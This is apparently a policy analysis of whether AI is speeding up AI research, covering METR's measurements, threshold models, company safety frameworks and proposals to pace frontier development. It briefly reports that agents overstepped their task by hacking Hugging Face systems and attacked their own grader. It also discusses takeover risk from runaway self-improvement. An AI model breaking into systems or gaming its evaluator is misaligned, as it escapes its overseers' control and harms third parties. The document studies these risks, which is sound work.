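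Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, points out that other work can limit how much extra code is worth writing. Suppose that research needs code and other work, such as choosing experiments, in fixed proportions, and that the other work used to take half of a researcher's day. Even if writing code took no time, the researcher could only double the output of both. An eightfold increase would require the other work to have taken at most an eighth of the day. More likely, engineers now write more code for each result.

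In a test that comes closer to research itself, Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. A Claude model that could see how each session ended then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%. The test can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because it covers only moments when they had gone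 wrong. The improvement between models is more informative, because they were all tested on the same cases.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the total running time of the company's AI agents overtook the hours of human work in its research organisation only that summer. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The number of experiments per researcher was also at a record high, but the company had far more computing power than the year before, which would have raised that number anyway. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

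Google DeepMind reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

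Both statements can be true, because help from AI may mostly be preventing a slowdown, as in Burtsev's weak scenario. A steady index is therefore poor evidence that the loop is weak. It doesn't support Kavukcuoglu's claim either, because nobody can observe how fast Google would have progressed without AI.

### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to be done with or without permission to use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

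That result applies to tools that are now almost two years old. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes a repeat of the trial with about 40 developers. In early 2026, METR concluded from the new data that AI was probably speeding developers up materially, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. The trial tended to miss the people and work that AI helps most, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI and others declined to take part.

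In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers elsewhere found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

The first trial is a reason to discount such answers. The developers thought they needed 20% less time but needed 19% more, so they overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated theirs by the same proportion, their fourfold gain would be 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether they did. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

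### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

One can measure research speed by how fast the models improve instead of by asking people how productive they feel. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

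Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after. The scores of unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which doesn't fit a single jump. Outsiders who track only released models would therefore see an acceleration later than the company does.

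METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, but thinks that causes other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. New training methods may be one such cause. Epoch AI, a research group, found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, though a fourth showed no acceleration. The first of these models came out in 2024, so their arrival can't explain a change after October 2025. But companies have kept expanding the reinforcement learning used to train them, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. That can speed up progress even if AI does none of the research.

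Readers can't check the 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic had also redacted important evidence in August, when it stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the risk report, and that this version also called it plausible that the company had exceeded 2. In a separate review of the report, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

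METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* found no appreciable acceleration in published algorithmic improvements. The note calls this a puzzle because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they gave it. Companies may be keeping their improvements to themselves, or a few striking results may do little to speed up progress overall. It is more likely than not that Anthropic's models have been improving substantially faster, but the estimate of how much of this is due to AI is an informed judgement by people who saw the data.

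If AI really has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If algorithms normally contribute half of it and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total.
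2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour must speed up by the square of three, or ninefold.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner at the higher pace, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain it. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up from the newest internal models at about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure. But Cotra's figure depends strongly on its starting point, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks. With METR's figure of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about threefold.

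### The 15% threshold

A doubling of research speed doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends on three elasticities. They found usable estimates for two, but almost no evidence on the third, which is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. They therefore calculated how large that response would have to be to meet the condition.

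The return to research is the rate at which algorithms improve divided by the rate at which research effort grows. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, since staff numbers at leading laboratories have doubled or tripled annually and the stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold. The two rates are roughly equal, so the return is about 1.

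The other estimate comes from plotting ECI scores against training compute. A score one point higher goes with about 15% more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% better algorithms have the same effect. At a return of 1, research effort must then rise by 15% to keep progress from slowing. If one more point of capability makes research more than 15% more productive, progress speeds up without any extra people or chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model had raised research productivity by more than 15%.

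For the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, as engineers reported for Mythos Preview, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and it covers only human labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, and each point raises research effort by just over 4%.

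Both corrections push the estimate further below the threshold. But 9% per point is an average over more than a year. If engineers gained only 30% from the first ten points, then each of the last six added about 20%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is no more certain. The first three rows below use published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the last assumes faster growth in research effort than Cunningham and colleagues did.

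| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Required gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 7% |
| 3-fold | 6-fold | 25% |

In the third row, a gain of 9% would be enough. The fourth row may be closer to the present, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore too uncertain to tell whether the loop is above or below the threshold. It is mainly useful for showing which measurements would settle the question.

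Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask companies to report how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They found no public data on the cost of running AI for research.

### Forecasts after the METR report

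The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

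Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they name METR's assessment as the biggest reason. They estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about the result if AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

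| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in self-reported speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how many tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

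The dates are close together but not independent, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it. If the 1.7 is too high, several dates change at once. The last row has the additional weakness of using only runs that were very unlikely under the model, and a model that has just failed a test may not be a good guide to what follows. Lifland and colleagues call their search for the cause of the failure highly preliminary.

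In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who has modelled AI-driven growth for years, accepts the shorter timelines but is more cautious about what follows them. He separates the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He updates strongly towards the first claim because a moderate rise in capability has evidently brought a large rise in research labour.

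The second depends crucially on how much extra labour helps when laboratories can't run more experiments. If labour has already doubled the pace of research, a large speed-up is possible despite a shortage of computing power. But the shortage could still become serious later, and some algorithms may work only in ever larger training runs. Davidson therefore considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

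Economists have proposed further limits. Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues that AI may not raise productivity across the economy fast enough to pay for ever larger research budgets. Local opposition can also restrict the supply of computing power, and it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

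Some academics outside the field doubt that anything unusual is happening. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train". It is reasonable to suspect the companies' own figures, but METR took no payment from Anthropic. It is also hard to explain why a company looking for hype would publicly report a speed-up below 2 when it had privately reported that a higher figure was plausible.

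### Measurements that could show a crossing early

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report that AI now does much of the work of research while people still set its direction. They differ on whether this has made progress faster. That may reflect a real difference between the companies, or their indices may measure different things. An assessment of Google DeepMind with the same access METR had at Anthropic would help distinguish between these explanations.

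Capability scores respond late when AI speeds up AI research, because a better model first has to help researchers find better algorithms, which then have to go into the next training run. AI's effect on research should therefore change before the scores do.

The most useful measurement would be the gain in research productivity per point of capability, repeated with every new model. A company could give the new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before everyone else, keep computing power equal across teams and compare their results. The effect of a single point would be too small to detect, since the result of METR's first trial had an uncertainty range almost 40 percentage points wide. A trial could detect the difference between gains of 15% and 9% per point across five points, because the first compounds to a doubling of productivity and the second to an increase of about 54%.

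Spending data offer an easier check. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues combine this with older estimates of how well improving AI can substitute for using more of it. By their figures, a gain of 15% per point would require running AI to account for at least half of all research spending. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows that such a share can rise quickly, but it is weak evidence that the share is large, because a tiny share can grow 100-fold and still be small.

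Companies could also ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would barely help, experiments are the bottleneck, and the loop is weaker than the speed of coding suggests.

Lifland and colleagues already prefer to measure how much AI speeds up software engineers, rather than use METR's better-known "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation. The speed-up can also be compared directly with the threshold. If Anthropic's staff really went from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain, each point added more than 15% unless the models improved by at least eight points in between. Both figures are self-reported, but a trial comparing two recent models would measure the difference. It should be easier to recruit for than METR's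 trial because nobody would have to work without AI.

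## Rules meant to act before AI progress accelerates

AI companies' own rules for AI research take effect late, once AI can replace research staff or has made progress much faster. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would take effect whenever a company finishes a more capable model, even if nobody has measured an acceleration. Anthropic is now trying out a much shorter version. It is doubtful whether either would slow progress enough to matter.

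### What the companies' own rules react to

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and what the company will do when a model reaches them. For AI research, all three frameworks name a capability level and a measured speed-up, and reaching either triggers the company's response. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

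| Company | Capability level | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Models improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automation |
| Google DeepMind | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Use of AI has made progress "substantially" faster than in the past |
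| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | A superhuman AI research scientist | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Anthropic's doubling refers to how fast models improve, not to how productive researchers are. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold total gain. At twice that rate, two years of progress would take one year, for an 81-fold gain. The baseline includes the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. METR's estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier rate, just below double, and its uncertainty range includes double, though the two baselines may differ.

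A doubling also counts if Anthropic expects one, so the company can act on a projection. But Anthropic itself decides whether to expect one.

OpenAI treats the superhuman scientist as a leading indicator and the fivefold speed-up as a lagging one. Under Chan and colleagues' equation, with their central values, the pace doubles after about 9.5 months, reaches five times its original level after about 15, and becomes infinite after 19. If the fivefold pace has to last three months before it counts, the lagging indicator would be met less than one month before the pace becomes infinite. Delays in real research would lengthen the final stage, but a trigger at twice the original pace would leave much more time.

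The consequences of reaching a threshold also differ, and OpenAI's are the strictest on paper. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release, and it must halt development until it has specified them. Google DeepMind must protect the model against theft, and it must reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing the model or using it for dangerous internal work, including automating AI research. It can continue developing the model before it has reduced that risk.

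Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and search the logs for problems, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish a risk report that at least one outside expert reviews, but it does not have to stop training. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the relevant goals in the company's safety roadmap, and Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments.

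### Thresholds that moved and buffers without numbers

Companies test their models only at intervals, so a model could pass the danger level between two tests. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, therefore called for a buffer, with tests that would give a warning while the danger level was still a sixfold scale-up away. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not predict so far ahead with confidence. Anthropic had chosen the number without any experiments to support it, whereas criticality analysts derive part of their margin from benchmark experiments.

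Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its critical levels but doesn't say how much earlier. It can test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up. A fixed gap in capability gives less warning as progress accelerates, so the company would have to notice the acceleration before it could widen the gap. The only fixed deadline for a full assessment is a model's first release outside the company, but any speed-up of research begins with internal use.

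Anthropic has changed its research threshold several times. In March 2025, it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that can fully automate entry-level research work and one for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. In February 2026, it ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold, but wrote that doing so was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold for research, although Anthropic says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. A separate threshold, for AI systems that could plausibly commit sabotage inside a company, partly overlaps with the old entry-level one.

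The new policy originally referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic ruled out that interpretation. It says the substance of the policy did not change. The clarification still matters because in March its research teams had estimated that Mythos Preview increased their productivity about fourfold. If that estimate was even roughly right, Anthropic would already have crossed a threshold based on doubling productivity.

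In the same rewrite, Anthropic gave up its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

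Outsiders have had little say in deciding whether a company has crossed its threshold. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in GPT-5.5's safety documentation without any external evaluator. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outside review matters most when the threshold is a measured speed-up, because reasonable analyses of the same scores can differ by more than a factor of two.

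### Amodei's case for slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Pacing means slowing progress without stopping it. Dario Amodei had asked for less in June. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes his plan then as mandatory outside testing for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover four risks, including automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed.

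By September, Amodei no longer thought testing was enough, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

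His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step at once.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when others first called for one, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Researchers can see what goes wrong in today's models, so he expects an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much safety research companies do in the meantime.

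In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the frontier as a whole and set a speed limit to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially.

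Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training each model that advances the frontier. It can still use the model for safety research during the wait, so safety researchers briefly have a better tool than those trying to make AI more powerful.

The trigger is simpler than a doubling of progress, since a company knows when it has finished training a model. But someone still has to decide whether the model is "significantly" more capable and which research counts as improving capabilities. A company could also release many small updates, none of which would count as significant.

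In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that safeguards would have to be in place before each increase in capability. Yet the first goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, is to build an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people in the loop.

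*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a shared measure for those limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Developers can track it during training, long before anyone uses the model for research. But it is a poor measure of the skills a model gains later from practising tasks, which matter a great deal for AI research.

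### What a wait does to the feedback loop

Burtsev's model gives a rough estimate of how the waiting period would affect growth. When a laboratory produces advances very quickly, the growth rate of a small lead approaches ln(R_AI) divided by the length of the loop. If the loop lengthens by the full wait, growth slows in proportion. This arithmetic is illustrative, not a forecast, and the doubling times assume an R_AI of 1.2.

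| Wait | Half-year loop: growth slows by | Half-year loop: doubling time | One-month loop: growth slows by | One-month loop: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23 months | – | 3.8 months |
| 14 days | 7% | 25 months | 32% | 5.6 months |
| 60 days | 25% | 30 months | 66% | 11 months |
| 90 days | 33% | 34 months | 75% | 15 months |

A wait has a larger effect when each round of research is shorter, so it would slow a laboratory most in the situation people worry about, when AI has cut each round to a few weeks. With the lowest throughput in Burtsev's examples, even a 90-day wait slows growth by only about 2%.

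None of the waits in the table changes the threshold, because R_AI does not depend on how long a round takes. With a wait, a supercritical loop grows more slowly but stays supercritical. The exception would be a wait so long that new models are obsolete before researchers can use them, because less of the gain would then reach their successors.

The wait probably adds less than its full length to the loop, because researchers can keep working with the previous model and prepare experiments to run when the wait ends. The wait also does not slow faster loops, such as improvements to the software around an existing model. If it did apply to every loop, it would rule out growth that becomes infinite by a fixed date.

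Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's own model, which simulates the whole path to more advanced AI:

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

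These are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement, which is stricter than what Amodei proposes. Even so, the estimated gain is a matter of months, while Amodei hopes for a year or two.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training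 further if necessary.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both can be right, because six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead, but its researchers keep working during the delay and make up most of the lost time. The delay should mainly be judged by whether the new model is safer and harder to steal.

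Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic has given up by pausing pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was about to use its computers for later training stages anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them report on it.

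### Too small, too dangerous to stop, or premature

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that AI needs six more generations to get beyond human control and that progress stops during the waits. The trial would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. That is about three times the AI Futures Project's estimate for white-collar work, so if anything he overstates what the wait achieves. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, and thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do.

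The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. It would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes much of Amodei's proposed law but calls the safety standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

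In the essay, Amodei had already rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. His case depends mostly on the last reason. If safe development takes one or two years of extra work, a moderate slowdown may be enough, but if it takes ten, none of Anthropic's measures is nearly sufficient. Neither side has a method for estimating how much extra time is needed.

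Other critics think strong restrictions are premature. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies, if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They prefer policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They wrote before METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic, but faster research inside a laboratory does not refute their expectation that the rest of the economy will adopt AI slowly.

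Their objection is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against a short wait. A two-week wait does little harm to a company, which can drop the rule at any time, so even a modest probability of runaway progress could justify waiting. A halt of several years would need correspondingly better evidence, because it would postpone medical and economic benefits for everyone.

Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes a practical objection from a commentator who likes the idea of a speed limit on AI but has no idea how to measure the speed. Lifland, who shares some of this concern, expects disputes whenever a regulator has to judge whether a model is safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require anyone to recognise an acceleration, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from other uses of the same chips.

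### What the US government supports

The US government has accepted more oversight of AI companies but no legal limit on how fast they develop AI. Amodei writes that the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and he praises the White House for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. On 19 November, President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

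An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has gone further in practice, since it used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. But a rule tied to a release date does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

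Policymakers in Washington are also debating whether federal law should override state laws on AI. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz agrees. For an international limit, the United States and China would each need a way to verify that the other complies. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare one and to draw up joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities.

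## Where the comparisons with AI hold and where they fail

Writers who want governments to act early on AI often compare it to a nuclear pile, an epidemic or climate change. The comparisons are good evidence that a feedback loop of any kind can cross its threshold without a visible change. However, they cannot show how close AI research is to its threshold. People could also test their models of each precedent in ways that nobody has yet managed for AI.

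### The Chicago pile as a warning

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used Fermi's pile as a warning since 2008, when he pointed out in his essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that one more uranium brick can take k from 0.9994 to 1.0006. Anyone who expected the 57th layer to behave much like the 56th would have been dangerously wrong. He called the analogy with self-improving AI "inexact" and left readers to work it out.

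A fuller version appears in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The pile had no containment building, and school dropouts waiting for their military draft stacked the blocks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile avoided disaster because Fermi understood the reaction. He knew that raising k another 0.65% would make it uncontrollable, so he stopped at 1.0006. They also argue that inspectors and rulebooks would not have protected people who did not know why the bricks were warm, and that AI developers understand their systems far less well than Fermi understood the pile.

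Foresight mattered less in the nuclear case than this comparison suggests. Fermi's estimates of k were slightly too low, and his team found the threshold in time because they measured neutrons every night. AI developers lack such a measurement as well as a theory. In later decades, plant workers still caused accidents even though specialists knew the physics well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Castle Bravo test as a surprise. They attribute it to an overlooked lithium-7 reaction, an explanation that Bates and Chadwick contradicted in 2024. The newer account would support their argument better, because an error that experts still cannot identify after seventy years is harder to guard against than an overlooked reaction.

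A reader commenting on *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* made the more basic objection that Fermi had used a powerful model to make a precise prediction, while Yudkowsky had no such model and was mainly telling Robin Hanson not to trust his own model. Hanson, an economist, was debating Yudkowsky at the time and thought a sudden takeoff of AI unlikely.

The 2025 supplement answers this kind of objection with an invented dialogue. One character sees no reason to stop stacking bricks while scientists disagree about where the threshold is. The other replies that the disagreement is a reason to stop, because it shows that nobody understands the bricks well enough. This argument is persuasive if there is evidence that a threshold is within reach. In the dialogue, that evidence is the jump in the bricks' power when someone brings them together. The nearest equivalent for AI is the recent speed-up of research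 at Anthropic, but a feedback loop well below its threshold could also produce that speed-up.

The analogy concerns only how a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive, though some readers take it to be about the power of nuclear weapons. In 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that this jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, two sources of very different strength with nothing in between. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI.

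Even that change is sudden only because the rounds are short. In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how abruptly AI would take off, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a gradual build-up. Yudkowsky objected that a pile behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. But two loops with those factors, starting at the same size, need about 350 rounds before one is twice the size of the other. That takes about half a minute in a reactor, but it would take more than 170 years if each round lasted half a year. The gap would grow faster if the factor kept rising, so the speed of an AI takeoff depends on how far the loop goes past the threshold and how long each round takes.

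### One variable or two

A reader of that debate objected that a pile has two variables, while the simplest models of self-improving AI have only one. The amount of uranium determines k, and k determines whether the number of neutrons grows. The neutrons can multiply a thousandfold without any increase in the uranium. In the simple AI models, intelligence determines its own growth. The reader suggested fire as a better comparison, since a fire produces the heat that keeps it burning.

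The objection applies only partly to Burtsev's model, which treats the capability of AI, the baseline pace of research and the strength of the feedback as separate quantities. Two laboratories with equally capable AI can have different values of R_AI, for instance because more of the AI-written improvements pass testing at one of them, just as two piles with the same number of neutrons can have different values of k.

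The separation is incomplete because the strength of the feedback changes as AI improves. In Burtsev's weak scenario, R_AI rises above 1 even though baseline research effort stays the same. As AI gets better, more of its improvements make it into the next system, and for a while this outweighs the growing difficulty of research. Fermi's pile stayed at the k its builders left it at, so they could stop at layer 57. An AI loop could cross the threshold just by continuing to make progress, so keeping it a chosen distance below that point would take active effort.

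The 1946 study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere is a closer nuclear parallel to AI than the pile is. Heat drove the reaction and was also produced by it, and the physicists compared gains with losses at each temperature, much as Burtsev compares gain with hardening at each level of capability. They could reach a conclusion without an experiment because physics set upper limits on the unknown quantities. For example, nuclei cannot fuse more often than they collide. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how much AI can help AI research.

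### A loop at 0.6 of its threshold

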